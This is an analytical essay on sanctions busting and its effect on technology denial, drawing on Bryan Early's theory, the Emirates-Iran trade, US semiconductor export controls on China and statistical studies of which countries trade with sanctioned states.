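# Sanctions busting by third-party firms and states as a threat to technology denial

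## What is sanctions busting, and when does it defeat technology denial?

Sanctions busting is trade or aid from other countries that replaces what a country has lost to sanctions. The state that imposes the sanctions or export controls is the sender, and the state or firm they are aimed at is the target. Any other state, or a firm based in one, is a third party, even if it is a close ally of the sender. When the United States stopped its companies from selling certain chipmaking machines to China, the Netherlands and Japan became third parties because Dutch and Japanese companies also make such machines.

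Such controls are a form of technology denial, in which the sender withholds goods and know-how so that the target lacks a capability, whether or not the target changes its policy. Research on sanctions busting has mostly dealt with sanctions meant to make a government change its policy, and outside supply works differently in the two cases.

### Five kinds of outside supply

In *Busted Sanctions*, a study of US sanctions since 1950, Bryan Early distinguishes states that bust sanctions through trade from those that do so through aid. In the first group, private firms sell to the target for profit, and their government at most protects them. In the second, the government itself pays to support the target for political reasons. Early expects aid-based busting to be much rarer because trade can earn money, while aid always costs it. For technology controls, it helps to divide trade-based busting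 further, because a sender needs different means to counter each kind.

The simplest form of sanctions busting is lawful backfilling, in which a company in a third country supplies the target with goods that the sender's companies may no longer sell it, without breaking the third country's laws. Most of the chip-tool trade that worries American legislators is lawful backfilling.

In re-export, a middleman imports goods and sells them on to another country. Early recalls walking past scores of dhows in Dubai in 2005, stacked high with American products bound for Iran. The merchants may have broken no local law, even if US law prohibited the shipments.

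Smuggling breaks the law of some country along the route and depends on concealment, but it can be hard to separate from legal trade. In 2012, after the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments, Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, and Iranians spent the lira on gold. When direct shipments to Iran drew bad publicity, couriers flew the gold to Dubai instead, mostly in their hand luggage. The United Arab Emirates let each visitor bring in up to 50 kilograms, so the 36 tons that Turkey shipped there that August would have taken about 720 trips at the full allowance, all of them legal on arrival. The gold then disappeared from view in Dubai, where more than 200 ships left for Iran each day.

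The sender's own firms can also relocate their sales. Halliburton, an American oil-services company, moved its headquarters to the Emirates after Congress investigated a subsidiary's business with Iran, and Early thinks the move is consistent with a wish to escape US sanctions. Sales of chip tools can be rerouted without the seller moving its headquarters. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, Chinese firms used to obtain controlled American tools and spare parts without a licence by going through partners based abroad.

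Finally, a state can provide aid, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba during the Cold War. Scholars call such a state a black knight. Its aid can keep a government solvent for decades, but a black knight can supply a particular machine only if it has one or can get one.

The term "busting" reflects the sender's point of view. Early notes that much of the trade is legal, though it goes against the spirit of the sanctions. In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated the leading makers of chipmaking tools and objected strongly to their sales in China, but said it was not accusing any of them of violating US, Dutch or Japanese law.

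The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026 that would extend US controls to equipment from allied countries that failed to adopt comparable ones. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). In a statement reported in Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), the government said the bill's reach over Dutch sales to China was unacceptable between partners. A Dutch exporter with a valid Dutch licence is sanctions busting only if one takes the American restriction as the baseline. The term is still useful for describing an economic effect, the replacement of withheld supply, as long as it isn't read as a legal judgment.

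### Changing a policy and withholding a capability

Early defines economic sanctions as restrictions on commerce meant to compel a change in behaviour. When they work, they do so by imposing costs. Suppose sanctions cost a government $10 billion a year, and the policy it would have to abandon is worth $8 billion a year to it. The government then has reason to give way. But if traders in a neighbouring port restore $3 billion of the loss, the sanctions cost it only $7 billion and it can hold out. It hardly matters whether the traders provide gold, wheat or a market for natural gas, and even goods that arrive late and overpriced offset part of the loss.

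Technology denial is judged differently, by whether the target gets the capability. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said America was a couple of years ahead of China in artificial intelligence and chip design, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." On that view, no concession from Beijing would end the controls, so their success depends on whether Chinese factories can make the chips, not on the cost to China. A target can therefore win back most of its lost trade and still lack the capability. It can also defeat the control by paying five times the old price for one essential machine, even though that leaves it poorer.

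Outside supply defeats denial only where it provides something that the target can neither make nor do without. Both conditions are matters of degree. A target may manage without the best machine by using an older one more slowly, and it may learn to make its own in three years or in fifteen. The Select Committee expects China to pursue its own chip industry whatever anyone does, and wants to make that pursuit as hard and expensive as possible. A sender that mainly wants to gain time still partly succeeds if the target gets only a poor substitute, and gets it late.

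### What a chip factory needs

A chip factory builds circuits on discs of silicon, called wafers, one layer at a time. Deposition tools lay down a thin film of material. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching tools cut away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Cleaning tools remove the residue, and measurement tools check that each layer has the right thickness, lines up with the one below and has no defects. The wafer repeats this cycle many times. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the Select Committee.

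The industry grades chips by node, a label in nanometres (nm) that roughly tracks how small and closely packed the features are. The Select Committee classes logic chips, the kind that compute, as advanced at 16/14 nm and below, foundational from there up to 40 nm, and legacy above 40 nm. The best chips today are at about 3 nm. Older chips are still in demand for cars, factories and weapons, which complicates denial because many of the same tools are used to make both older and advanced chips.

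Lithography largely decides how small a chip's features can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. The most capable of them, immersion machines, print through a layer of water, which sharpens the image. They produce 28 nm-class features in one exposure, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and can reach 7 nm if the factory splits a pattern over several exposures. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns directly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has not been able to sell them to China since 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that US officials told the company in June 2026 they believed one might be operating there. ASML flatly denied it, and the officials have published no evidence. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is the size of a school bus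 and needs constant servicing, so smuggling one by courier would not work.

Five companies that build such equipment, known as toolmakers, hold an estimated 80–85% of the market. Three are American. Applied Materials makes tools for most steps other than lithography, Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA on measurement. The Dutch firm ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon selling mainly older types. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, along with the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. Its range overlaps heavily with Lam's and Applied's, so buyers could turn to it if the United States alone banned sales of etching tools. They would have no alternative supplier if the Netherlands banned sales of EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

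A hypothetical production line shows why replacing one tool may achieve little. The owner wants to finish 1,000 wafers a week, so each of the line's five steps needs enough machines to handle that many. The sender's companies make the etching and measurement tools, and third-country companies make the rest.

| Wafers per week each step can handle | Deposition | Lithography | Etching | Cleaning | Measurement | Good wafers finished |
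|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sender bans its tools | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider supplies etching tools | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Another supplies some measurement tools | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

The line's output is the smallest number in its row. When the outsider starts selling etching tools, trade figures would show a large new flow of equipment, but the factory would still produce nothing useful. The much smaller sale of measurement tools damages the control, and further etching tools after that do not raise output. Dollar value alone is therefore a poor measure of how much backfilling weakens the control.

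In practice, a factory without enough measurement tools would still produce wafers, but with many more faulty chips on them. A factory that already owns its machines keeps running after a ban on new ones for as long as it can get parts and repairs. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, relayed an estimate that China has 343 immersion machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7 nm chips without EUV. Production without EUV is slower, though. If a layer takes three exposures where EUV would take one, a lithography machine gets through a third as many layers in the same time, and the extra rounds also tie up etching and deposition tools.

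The target's ability to make the technology itself also changes. In 2025 the Select Committee wrote that China had produced no commercially viable DUV machine. By July 2026 a state-backed group in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines for delivery within the year, with the first to go to the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) more cautiously described this as a move towards limited commercial deployment. That caution seems right. Only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, and a few initial deliveries do not settle whether that was wrong. But once Chinese immersion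 machines work reliably in volume, whether ASML sells its own to China will matter much less to technology denial.

### The rules that outside supply gets around

American controls on chip tools differ in whom they cover, and each leaves a different gap. Exports to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List need a licence but are not banned. The department added SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, to the list in 2020 and continued to grant licences for sales to it. A listed company may also have affiliates that are not listed. In September 2025 the department issued a rule to extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

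Country-wide controls apply to every buyer in China, so a listed company gains no advantage by buying through an unlisted affiliate. They cover more than three dozen types of tool that only advanced production requires, but not tools that work for both advanced and older chips, which the Select Committee calls node-agnostic. An unlisted Chinese factory that makes older chips can buy node-agnostic tools without a licence, and may then pass them to another factory or use them to make better chips than regulators expected. For example, when the Select Committee wrote, the controls kept ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from advanced logic factories but not from the rest of China, although these machines can help to make 7 nm chips. A separate rule requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before they support advanced chip production in China in any way,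 including through repairs.

None of this would apply to a tool that a foreign company builds abroad without American staff. The United States covers such tools through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends its export controls to some foreign-made goods that use US technology. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip, and counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it. CSIS concludes that this definition includes practically every chip in the world, and that the rule therefore covers practically every modern chipmaking tool.

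Washington then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Both require their own licences for the most advanced tools and restrict some specified tools by customer, but neither blocks all equipment sales to companies on the Entity List. CSIS found that allied governments generally lack the legal powers to copy the American system. Tokyo Electron can therefore lawfully sell a listed Chinese factory an etching tool that Lam would need a licence to supply.

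## Why do firms and governments trade with a sanctioned country?

In his doctoral dissertation, *Trading with Sanctioned States*, Early (2009) examined why companies trade with sanctioned countries and why their governments allow it when a powerful ally objects. He argues that companies trade for profit and that their governments usually protect the trade, even when it harms their own foreign policy. Realists, the school of international relations scholars who explain what states do by their search for security, instead expect governments to decide who trades with a sanctioned country based on their allies and enemies.

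If the realists are right, the danger to a sender's sanctions comes from its rivals, and its allies are its safest partners. If Early is right, some of the worst damage will come from close allies that have good products and a lot of business to lose.

Most research before Early's treated sanctions as a contest between sender and target. He adds the third party, which has political and commercial ties to both. The sender wants to make the target give in with as little loss to itself as possible, while the target wants to reduce what it loses by holding out. Both may ask the third party for help. The sender sees no third party as neutral, because a government that does nothing leaves its firms free to keep trading with the target.

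The rest of Early's argument depends on three assumptions from liberalism, which in this field means a theory that starts with the people and groups inside a country rather than treating the state as a single actor. He assumes that individuals and groups pursue their own aims in a broadly rational way, that firms trade for profit, and that a government acts for some part of its society, chiefly the part whose support it needs.

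### The firm's decision

Sanctions let outsiders trade with the target on better terms. They take sellers out of the target's market, so those that remain can charge more, especially for a rare product with few makers. The target's exporters also lose customers and must cut their prices for the ones they can still reach. When much of the world put sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia in the 1960s, apartheid South Africa "extracted its full pound of flesh", in the words of a scholar Early quotes, while helping it with trade and transport.

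Suppose a toolmaker in a third country sells 40 machines a year to the sanctioned country and earns $2 million on each, for a profit of $80 million. The country imposing the sanctions then bans its own companies from selling there. The toolmaker now sells 70 machines and earns $5 million on each, for a profit of $350 million. Of the $270 million gain, $60 million comes from selling 30 more machines at the old margin. The other $210 million comes from the extra $3 million on every machine, which buyers pay because they have no other supplier.

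The example also shows how the sender's own ban makes it more expensive for others to join the sanctions. Before the ban, a government order to stop selling would have cost this company $80 million a year. After the ban, the same order costs it $350 million. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Early concludes that the more a third party earns from sanctions, the less likely it is to take part in them.

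The economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg called this a "Catch-22" for senders, because harsher sanctions distort the target's trade more and so make trading with it more profitable. Early applies the idea to coalitions as well. Suppose the sender persuades another supplier country to join the ban, and the toolmaker now sells 90 machines at a margin of $7 million each. Its profit is now $630 million, which gives it even more reason to stay out of the coalition. If every other supplier joins, the one that stays out has a monopoly.

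Outside firms' gains from sanctions are limited. If many countries make the product, competition among their firms will push the margin back down. Sanctions can also hurt outsiders, for example when a manufacturer needs a part from the sender and can no longer use it in goods for the target. Nobody knows how long sanctions will last, either. After a company builds a factory to serve the target, the sender may lift the ban within a year and let its own firms return to the market. Or the sender may punish foreign firms that trade with the target, or persuade their home government to join the sanctions. Statistical studies disagree about whether outsiders' losses or gains are usually larger.

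Every deal also has the ordinary costs of finding a partner, negotiating a contract, checking that the other side keeps to it and enforcing it if they don't. Sanctions make all of this harder, and Early thinks they therefore concentrate the target's trade in a few places, because ordering more from a known supplier is cheaper than vetting a new one in an unfamiliar country. He expects buyers to turn to large economies that can make substitutes, to neighbours, to countries that already trade heavily with the target, and to busy ports where a single shipment attracts little notice. Buyers of strategic goods have even fewer options, because only a few countries, mostly large economies, make them.

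### The government's decision

Early thinks a third party's government will seldom forbid the trade when much money is at stake. The firms that would lose business know exactly what they stand to lose and lobby hard, while the benefits of supporting an ally's sanctions are spread thinly over the whole country. The government would also lose tax revenue and have to pay for enforcement. *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks* (2025), citing Early, describes intermediary states that voiced support for sanctions but still let their own firms trade.

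The target can also put pressure on third parties, most effectively on those with high trade dependence, meaning that they conduct a large share of their total trade with the target. Landlocked countries near South Africa, such as Botswana and Zambia, relied on its transport links to reach the outside world, and South Africa used this to make them help it evade sanctions. In the 2000s, China's need for oil gave it a reason to oppose harsh United Nations sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme.

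To get third parties to stop trading, a sender can offer money or make threats. Compensation is difficult because nobody can say exactly what the third party would lose, and a favour on an unrelated matter doesn't help exporters who have lost their customers. Threats do the sender little harm if they work, but a lot if it has to carry them out. Since one more country's cooperation usually adds only a little to the chance of success, Early expects senders to choose carefully which countries to pressure, and to avoid confronting allies.

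Early's least intuitive claim is that an alliance with the sender can protect a country that busts its sanctions. A sender that punishes an ally's companies risks losing military cooperation that it needs for other purposes. The ally knows this, and so do firms choosing a country to trade from. How the ally behaves then depends on how much business it has with the target. An ally that sells the target $3 million of goods a year can comply at almost no cost, and probably will. One that earns $350 million has a strong reason to refuse, and can do so more safely than a country with no alliance. The university course notes *Sanctions Enforcement* quote a 2012 article in which Early concluded that Washington can best "gain the support of allies whose cooperation matters the least".

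This reasoning depends heavily on the premise that any one country's help is marginal. That is reasonable for wheat or refrigerators, but not when a single ally makes a machine the target needs, as the Netherlands does with EUV lithography. The ally's decision then determines whether the denial works, so the sender has good reason to press the ally far harder than Early's general argument implies.

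### The realist alternative

Realists assume that no authority stands above states and that each state must secure its own survival. Trade matters to realists because wealth can become military power. A government should therefore trade more with its allies, who strengthen its own side, and less with its rivals. Nobody had developed this reasoning into a full account of sanctions busting, so Early did it himself to give his own theory a serious competitor. He built on the idea of the black knight as Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues had used it.

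Governments sometimes aid a sanctioned country to frustrate a rival rather than to profit, as both superpowers did during the Cold War. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air at great expense. When the United States imposed sanctions on Cuba in 1960, the Soviet Union came to Cuba's aid. Realists expect great powers to do this more than other states because they have the motive and the means.

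| If the third party is ... | Early expects | Realists expect |
|---|---|---|
| a large economy, open to trade | more trade with the target | no general effect, though great powers help each other's targets |
| close to the target | more trade, some of it smuggled and unrecorded | no general effect |
| already a major trading partner of the target | more trade | security interests to outweigh the business |
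| an ally of the target | more trade | more trade |
| an ally of the sender | more trade if it has strong business ties to the target, less if it does not | less trade |
| a rival of the sender | no separate effect | more trade or aid |
| a rival of the target | less trade, because conflict makes deals riskier | less trade, because the government restricts it |

The row on the sender's allies best separates the two accounts. But trade figures alone cannot show motives, because a rise in exports looks the same in customs statistics whether companies sought profit or a ministry paid them to sell. So besides running statistical tests, Early made a detailed study of an American ally that had strong security reasons to avoid the target.

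### Why the Emirates traded with an adversary

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, in which Abu Dhabi has most of the oil and leads the federal government, while Dubai's economy depends largely on trade. In 1992 Iran declared full sovereignty over three Gulf islands that the UAE claims. The UAE drew closer to the United States and signed a defence pact with it in 1994. In 1995 President Bill Clinton banned almost all American trade with Iran. The UAE's re-exports to Iran nevertheless grew from $1 billion in 1998 to $2.36 billion in 2002, although on the realist view it should have welcomed the chance to weaken a country that threatened it.

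In 1995 an executive at one of Dubai's largest appliance wholesalers told the *Washington Post* that his company had sent 60–70% of its General Electric stock on to Iran before the ban. He said it would lose that business if it obeyed the Americans, and "the American government is not going to compensate us". Profit margins on sanctions-busting sales reached 40%. Another Dubai trader estimated that the sanctions had raised the price of American computers in Iran by about 30% but stopped little of the trade. Iranian buyers paid the higher price and got the computers, which is consistent with the commercial theory.

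Dubai's rulers had little wish to interfere with trade with Iran. Merchants from the Persian side of the Gulf had settled there at the start of the twentieth century, drawn by the promise of duty-free trade, and by 2005 people of Persian descent made up roughly a quarter of the population. The emirate could also run its own commercial policy. It built free trade zones outside the reach of federal customs, where companies could import goods, repackage them and re-export them duty-free. In 2005 the largest of these, at Jebel Ali, housed 409 Iranian companies and 150 American ones. Most sanctions-busting deals through the zones were legal under Emirati law, even when they broke American law.

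The United States could have made this much harder. But from 1999 to early 2004 its Commerce Department turned down only 2% of applications to export licensed goods to the UAE, and from 2000 to 2003 it made just 114 checks on whether buyers there were who they claimed to be. The United States had also sold the UAE $8 billion in arms between 1997 and 2000, and its warships came to rely on Dubai's port. An official at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi said that trying to force export controls on the country "would be incredibly stupid", because it was America's only friend in the Gulf apart from Kuwait.

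The case fits Early's theory well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the alliance. The full American trade ban followed the defence pact by only a year, and Dubai's free zones were multiplying at the same time. Emirati exports to Iran grew rapidly after 1999, five years after the pact. Early grants that Dubai's commercial growth accounts for some of the increase in its trade with America. The case shows with more certainty that the defence pact did not stop the trade, and that American officials did not press hard against it despite having ample evidence of it.

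A realist could also argue that the trade served Emirati security, since an Iran that depended on Dubai had more to lose by attacking it. Early thinks the federal government came to reason this way only around the turn of the century, by which time Dubai's merchants had already been selling to Iran for decades.

Dubai's openness also had results that the Emirati government had not sought. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology used companies in Dubai to send equipment to Iran and Libya. A nuclear-armed Iran was plainly against the UAE's interests, and Early found no evidence that the federal government or Dubai's knew about the shipments. But officials who ask few questions about computers are unlikely to notice nuclear equipment. This matters more for technology denial than the trade in household goods does, because a government can undermine a control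 simply by keeping its ports easy to use.

### Support that loses money

The Soviet Union supported Cuba for reasons other than profit. After 1960 it set out to replace the trade Cuba had lost to American sanctions, and it kept up this support until the Cold War ended and Russia withdrew it. Venezuela under Hugo Chávez later became Cuba's leading patron.

In *Busted Sanctions*, Early argues that a government will take on the expense of supporting a sanctioned country only if it has a strong political stake in the outcome, often an ideological one, and money or goods to spare. It must also have no workable way to get the same result through ordinary trade, since it would rather defeat the sanctions while its companies make money. Even then it may decline, so the target's leaders have to seek patrons, as Fidel Castro did energetically. Some patrons also want their help to be seen. Chávez widely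 publicised his help to Cuba, which suggests that defying Washington was part of his aim.

The Soviet Union, Venezuela and Cold War China all met the three conditions, but China after the Cold War did not, because it both traded with Cuba and gave it aid. This exception leads Early to call for a minor revision to his theory, but it may matter more than that, since it suggests that a rich government can use public money to strengthen trade that would have happened anyway. *Chinese Overseas Investments and the Busting of U.S. Sanctions* similarly finds that Chinese state-owned firms were more likely than private Chinese firms to invest in countries that the United States had sanctioned or threatened with sanctions, and attributes this partly to government backing. State ownership makes it hard to separate a firm's commercial motives from political ones.

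Realism explains costly aid to North Korea better than costly aid to Cuba. Rivalry with Washington surely mattered to Moscow, but Early concluded that ideology played a major part in four cases of support for Cuba, and realism largely leaves ideology out. China has sent North Korea food, fuel and fertiliser and accounted for 84% of its external trade in 2012. Beijing has feared that a collapse would send refugees across the border and lead to a united, pro-Western Korea.

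Cuba also got a lot of help from firms and governments that traded with it for commercial reasons. Many more countries were willing to trade with it than to give it aid. Japan, a close American ally, became one of its leading trading partners during the Cold War, and European and Canadian firms entered the market when Soviet support ended. A patron can stop helping suddenly for reasons unrelated to the sanctioned country. That country is less likely to lose all its trading partners at once, because when one leaves, the others have more to gain by staying.

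### Sender firms that move their trade

The sender's own companies lose customers to sanctions, and scholars disagree about how those companies respond. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that they press their government to get other countries to join the sanctions, because they do not want foreign rivals to take the market they lost.

Early replies that Martin leaves out firms' option to keep selling from another country. Clifton Morgan and Navin Bapat had already argued in 2003 that firms often oppose their government's sanctions and look for ways around them when doing so is profitable. A company that can reach the target through a subsidiary or distributor in another country has no interest in seeing that country join the sanctions. It may well complain that foreigners are taking its business, but Early interprets such complaints as arguments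 for lifting the sanctions rather than widening them.

Early's main example is Halliburton, the oil-services company. In the 1990s its chief executive, Dick Cheney, lobbied Congress to end the sanctions on Iran. When the company decided in 2000 to open an office in Iran, it worked through its subsidiary in Dubai. Early judged that this did not explicitly break American law, though others disagreed. No court had convicted the company over the subsidiary's work when Early wrote.

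The Iran-Libya Sanctions Act of 1996 offers a broader test of Martin's view. It threatened to penalize foreign companies that invested more than $20 million a year in Iran's energy sector, so it would have restricted the rivals of American oil companies. If Martin is right, those American companies should have fought for it. But Early found that American business made almost no effort to get it passed. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, helped draft it and pushed it through Congress. When the law came up for renewal in 2001, American companies were asking the Bush administration to reopen trade with Iran.

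*Profiting from Sanctions* (Barry and Kleinberg, 2015) extends the argument from trade to investment. According to the summary in *Sanctions Enforcement*, it argues that firms from the sender's country invest in third countries that already bust sanctions or seem likely to. A firm that owns the foreign business has more control than one that hires a middleman, and it keeps more of the inflated profit. If the firm invested in the target itself, the local government might seize its assets, or its own government might blacklist it.

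Some companies accept those dangers. Hooe (2025), in *Studies on International Sanctions and Foreign Direct Investments*, found that export bans led larger American multinationals with more cash to increase mergers and acquisitions inside the sanctioned countries. These firms also tended to have dealt with sanctions before. This differs from the route Barry and Kleinberg describe, but it too is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company shut out of a market tries to shut out everyone else.

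Martin and Early may both be right, but about different companies. For example, a firm might have earned $100 million a year from the target before the sanctions. If it can still earn $60 million through a subsidiary abroad, it will want third countries to keep trading with the target. But if the law also covers its subsidiaries and it earns nothing there, its foreign rivals could take over the market, spend the profits on better products and win $20 million of its business elsewhere. The firm would then be better off if those rivals were shut out too, so it would have a reason to lobby for that.

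Moving operations abroad is a less effective way to avoid American controls on chip tools than it was to avoid the Iran sanctions of the 1990s, because the controls cover American citizens working abroad and many foreign-made goods that use American technology. An American toolmaker would still prefer no controls, but if it must comply with them, it has more reason than Halliburton had to want the same rules applied to its Dutch and Japanese competitors.

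## Which countries bust sanctions, and how much does it matter?

Early's theory and the realist theory make different predictions about who busts sanctions, especially about the sender's allies. Trade records can be used to test these predictions, but the first economists to use them asked the simpler question of whether a country's trade with the rest of the world rises or falls when the United States sanctions it.

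*Improving analyses of sanctions busting* (Golub, 2020) reviews studies of how US sanctions affect targets' trade with other countries, and their findings conflict. Caruso (2003) found that between 1960 and 2000, trade between targets of US sanctions and the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, rose under moderate sanctions and fell under severe ones. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (2007), using data for 1999 alone, found that severe sanctions were especially likely to increase a target's trade with other countries. Yang and colleagues (2004) found both patterns in trade with the European Union and Japan between 1980 and 1998. In a later study with data up to 2003, they found that US sanctions reduced targets' trade with EU countries but that sanctions busting gradually increased.

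Averages can also hide the new suppliers that matter most to the target. If one country sells the target an extra $500 million of goods while fifty others each sell it $10 million less, its total trade has not changed, but it has gained a major supplier. Golub points out that the early studies made little effort to explain why some countries' trade with a target rises while others' falls.

### How Early identified the busters

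PoliSciData's *Allies Are More Likely to Bust Sanctions, New Analysis Shows* summarises a 2009 article in which Early identified the countries that busted sanctions in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. His dissertation, which contains a very similar analysis of 76 cases, gives the full rule for identifying them. To count as a buster, a third country must account for at least 5% of the target's total trade. Its imports from the target, or its exports to it, must also grow at least 5 percentage points faster than they did on average in the three years before the sanctions.

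A country whose exports to the target had been growing by 4% a year would qualify only if those exports grew by at least 9% in a year under sanctions. In later years, any growth would be enough, as long as the country kept its 5% share of the target's trade.

Few countries meet this standard. The dissertation follows each third country through each year of each sanctions episode, and only 1,495 of the 63,778 resulting observations (2.3%) qualify. They include expected cases, such as the Soviet Union's trade with Cuba and South Africa's with Rhodesia, but also Japan's trade with Cuba and Spain's with Libya.

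Economic size made the most difference. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of a country's economy, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied its odds of being a buster by 3.8, compared with 1.3 for openness to trade and 1.2 for trade dependence on the target. A defence pact, in which countries promise to defend each other if attacked, multiplied the odds by 1.5 if it was with the target and by 1.4 if it was with the sender. Great powers and the sender's rivals were no more likely than other countries to be busters, which is a problem for realists because their theory should have fitted the Cold War best.

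The sender's allies are more likely to bust sanctions, contrary to the realist prediction, but the difference is small in absolute terms. If a country without a pact with the sender has a 2.3% chance of being a sanctions buster in a given year, an otherwise identical ally has a chance of about 3.2%.

Part of the effect of size comes from the rule itself, because a small country can triple its sales to the target and still have far less than 5% of the target's trade. Official trade figures also miss smuggling. Countries that border the target had only about a quarter of other countries' odds of qualifying, and Early thinks much of their trade moved into smuggling, but he had no data to check this.

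### Allies with something to lose

Early (2012), in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States*, studied 96 episodes of American sanctions. The results supported his claim that an ally's behaviour depends on how much business it does with the target.

The dissertation also includes a close counterpart of this study, covering 102 US sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2000. Early began with a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining trade between two countries. It predicts more trade between large economies and less between distant ones, with adjustments for factors like a shared language. He fitted the model to pairs of countries that were free of US sanctions, then used it to estimate how much each third country would have traded with a sanctioned target without the sanctions. Actual trade was below the estimate in 60% of cases and above it in 33%, and in the rest both were zero. Finally,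 he looked for the traits of countries that traded more than predicted.

An American ally that did no business with the target traded about $54 million a year less with it, relative to the prediction, than a comparable country without a US pact. Each percentage point of trade dependence, meaning the target's share of the third country's trade, raised the ally's figure by about $125 million more than the other country's. The two were equal at a dependence of a little over 0.4%, and at 2% the ally traded almost $200 million more. In about 96% of the observations, though, dependence was below 2.5%.

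Measuring the result in dollars probably exaggerates the role of alliances. Suppose one country has $300 billion of total trade and another has $3 billion, and each does 2% of it with the target. If sanctions raise both countries' trade with the target by a tenth, the first gains $600 million and the second $6 million. Many of the world's largest trading countries are American allies, so alliances can appear to explain a difference that comes from size. Early adjusts for the size of the economy, but his adjustment adds the same amount whether or not a country depends on the target, so the problem remains.

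His two analyses together may explain why earlier scholars disagreed about severe sanctions. When an international organisation backed US sanctions, the average third country traded less with the target, but in the Cold War cases this backing multiplied the odds that a given country would become a major buster by 1.9. Financial sanctions also reduced the average country's trade, while sanctions that combined financial, import and export restrictions multiplied the odds of major busting by 2.7. The two analyses use different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that pressure drives most traders away and leaves more business for the few that stay.

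### Trading more than usual

Golub's objection starts from the definition of busting as trading with the target more than one normally would. Suppose that before the sanctions an ally of the target sells it $100 million of goods a year, and a similar country with no alliance sells it $50 million. Under the sanctions, the ally sells $110 million and the other country $75 million. Someone who looked only at the sanctions years would find the ally selling almost 50% more and might conclude that allies are the busters. But the ally already sold more before the sanctions. Its sales rose by $10 million, or 10%, while the other country's rose by $25 million, or 50%, replacing more of what the target had lost.

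Early's 2009 rule partly meets this objection because it compares a country's trade growth with its own earlier growth. His method for US sanctions is more vulnerable to it. In the dissertation version, the gravity model used to estimate normal trade does not include alliances. If allies usually trade more than their size and distance would suggest, the excess will look like a response to sanctions.

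Golub therefore put years with and without sanctions into a single gravity model. He gave every pair of countries its own baseline, which accounts for distance, language and anything else about the pair that does not change. He then estimated how each trait, such as a defence pact, normally affects trade and how much that effect changed when the United States imposed sanctions, since only the change is evidence about busting.

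Golub also changed how the model treats pairs of countries that do not trade with each other. Most gravity models use logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. Some scholars drop these pairs, which discards the cases in which an embargo worked completely. Early's dissertation adds one to every trade figure, which makes the result depend on whether the figures are in dollars or millions of dollars. Golub used a Poisson model, which accepts zeros. His data cover 122 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2006, with 71 targets and 199 third countries, and he analysed the years up to 1991 separately from those after.

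Several of the earlier findings did not hold up. During the Cold War, the target's allies traded more with it than other countries did, but this difference shrank when the United States imposed sanctions. After the Cold War, sanctions made no clear difference to allies' total trade with the target. Trade dependence alone did not predict extra trade under sanctions in either period. When the target and the third country were both democracies, their trade tended to fall relative to other pairs, although Early's Cold War study had found democracies more likely to bust sanctions for each other.

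Golub found no extra sanctions busting by American allies during the Cold War. He did find it from 1992 to 2006, but only in their exports to the target. For a country that does 1% of its trade with the target, a US defence pact is associated with exports to the target that are 16.6% higher without sanctions and 49.1% higher under them. Golub refers to these as imports at one point, but the figures come from his model of exports.

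Those percentages are the model's coefficients read directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small coefficients. With the exact conversion, an American ally would export about 18% more to the target in normal times than an otherwise identical country without a pact, and about 63% more under sanctions.

The gap between the two figures is more reliable than either figure. Because each pair of countries has its own baseline, Golub can estimate the normal effect of a US pact only from countries whose pacts began or ended in the period, such as the eastern European states that joined NATO. The estimate of the gap uses data from all the allies whose trading partners came under US sanctions or had them lifted. The gap also remained when Golub replaced the separate baselines with a looser method, whereas the result for total trade did not.

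He reads his results as support for Early's idea that allies bust sanctions in proportion to what they would lose by complying. In his estimates, the gap in exports does widen as dependence rises, but the rate is so imprecisely estimated that it could be zero. The evidence that US allies exported more under sanctions is much stronger than the evidence that this difference was largest among the most dependent allies.

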